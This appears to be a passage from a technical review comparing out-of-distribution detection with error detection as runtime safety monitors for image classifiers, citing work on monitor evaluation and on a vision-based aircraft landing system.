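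Unknown classes are the best argument for keeping OOD detection. The classifier cannot be right about them, so rejecting them never loses a correct prediction, as Guérin and colleagues acknowledge. They can also matter more than their effect on the average error rate suggests. If one image in 1,000 comes from an unknown class and the classifier gets 10% of the others wrong, catching that image only lowers the error rate from 10.09% to 10%, but the image might show an obstacle that the designers never considered. An operator may also want to respond to an unknown class by adding it to the classifier instead of asking for a second opinion on the existing classes.

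A monitor chosen for how well it catches errors on familiar images may well miss OOD images. Across 14 ImageNet classifiers, Li and colleagues found that logit-based scores accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average, at thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar ones. Guérin and colleagues partly address this problem by recommending that tests of error detection include OOD images. Such a test still has to give unknown classes enough weight, and the right weight depends on how common they are and how much harm results from missing them.

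Recent work on safety monitoring has mostly moved towards judging monitors by how well they catch the model's errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whatever distribution the images come from. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns vision-based aircraft landing, describes OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for detecting errors.

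*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a third target. Its monitor would discard a prediction if the network's internal representation lacked the meaningful features on which its output normally depends. Those features can be missing from the representation even when the image looks normal and the output is confident. A MAF fitted to pixels could not detect this because it has no access to the network's internal state.
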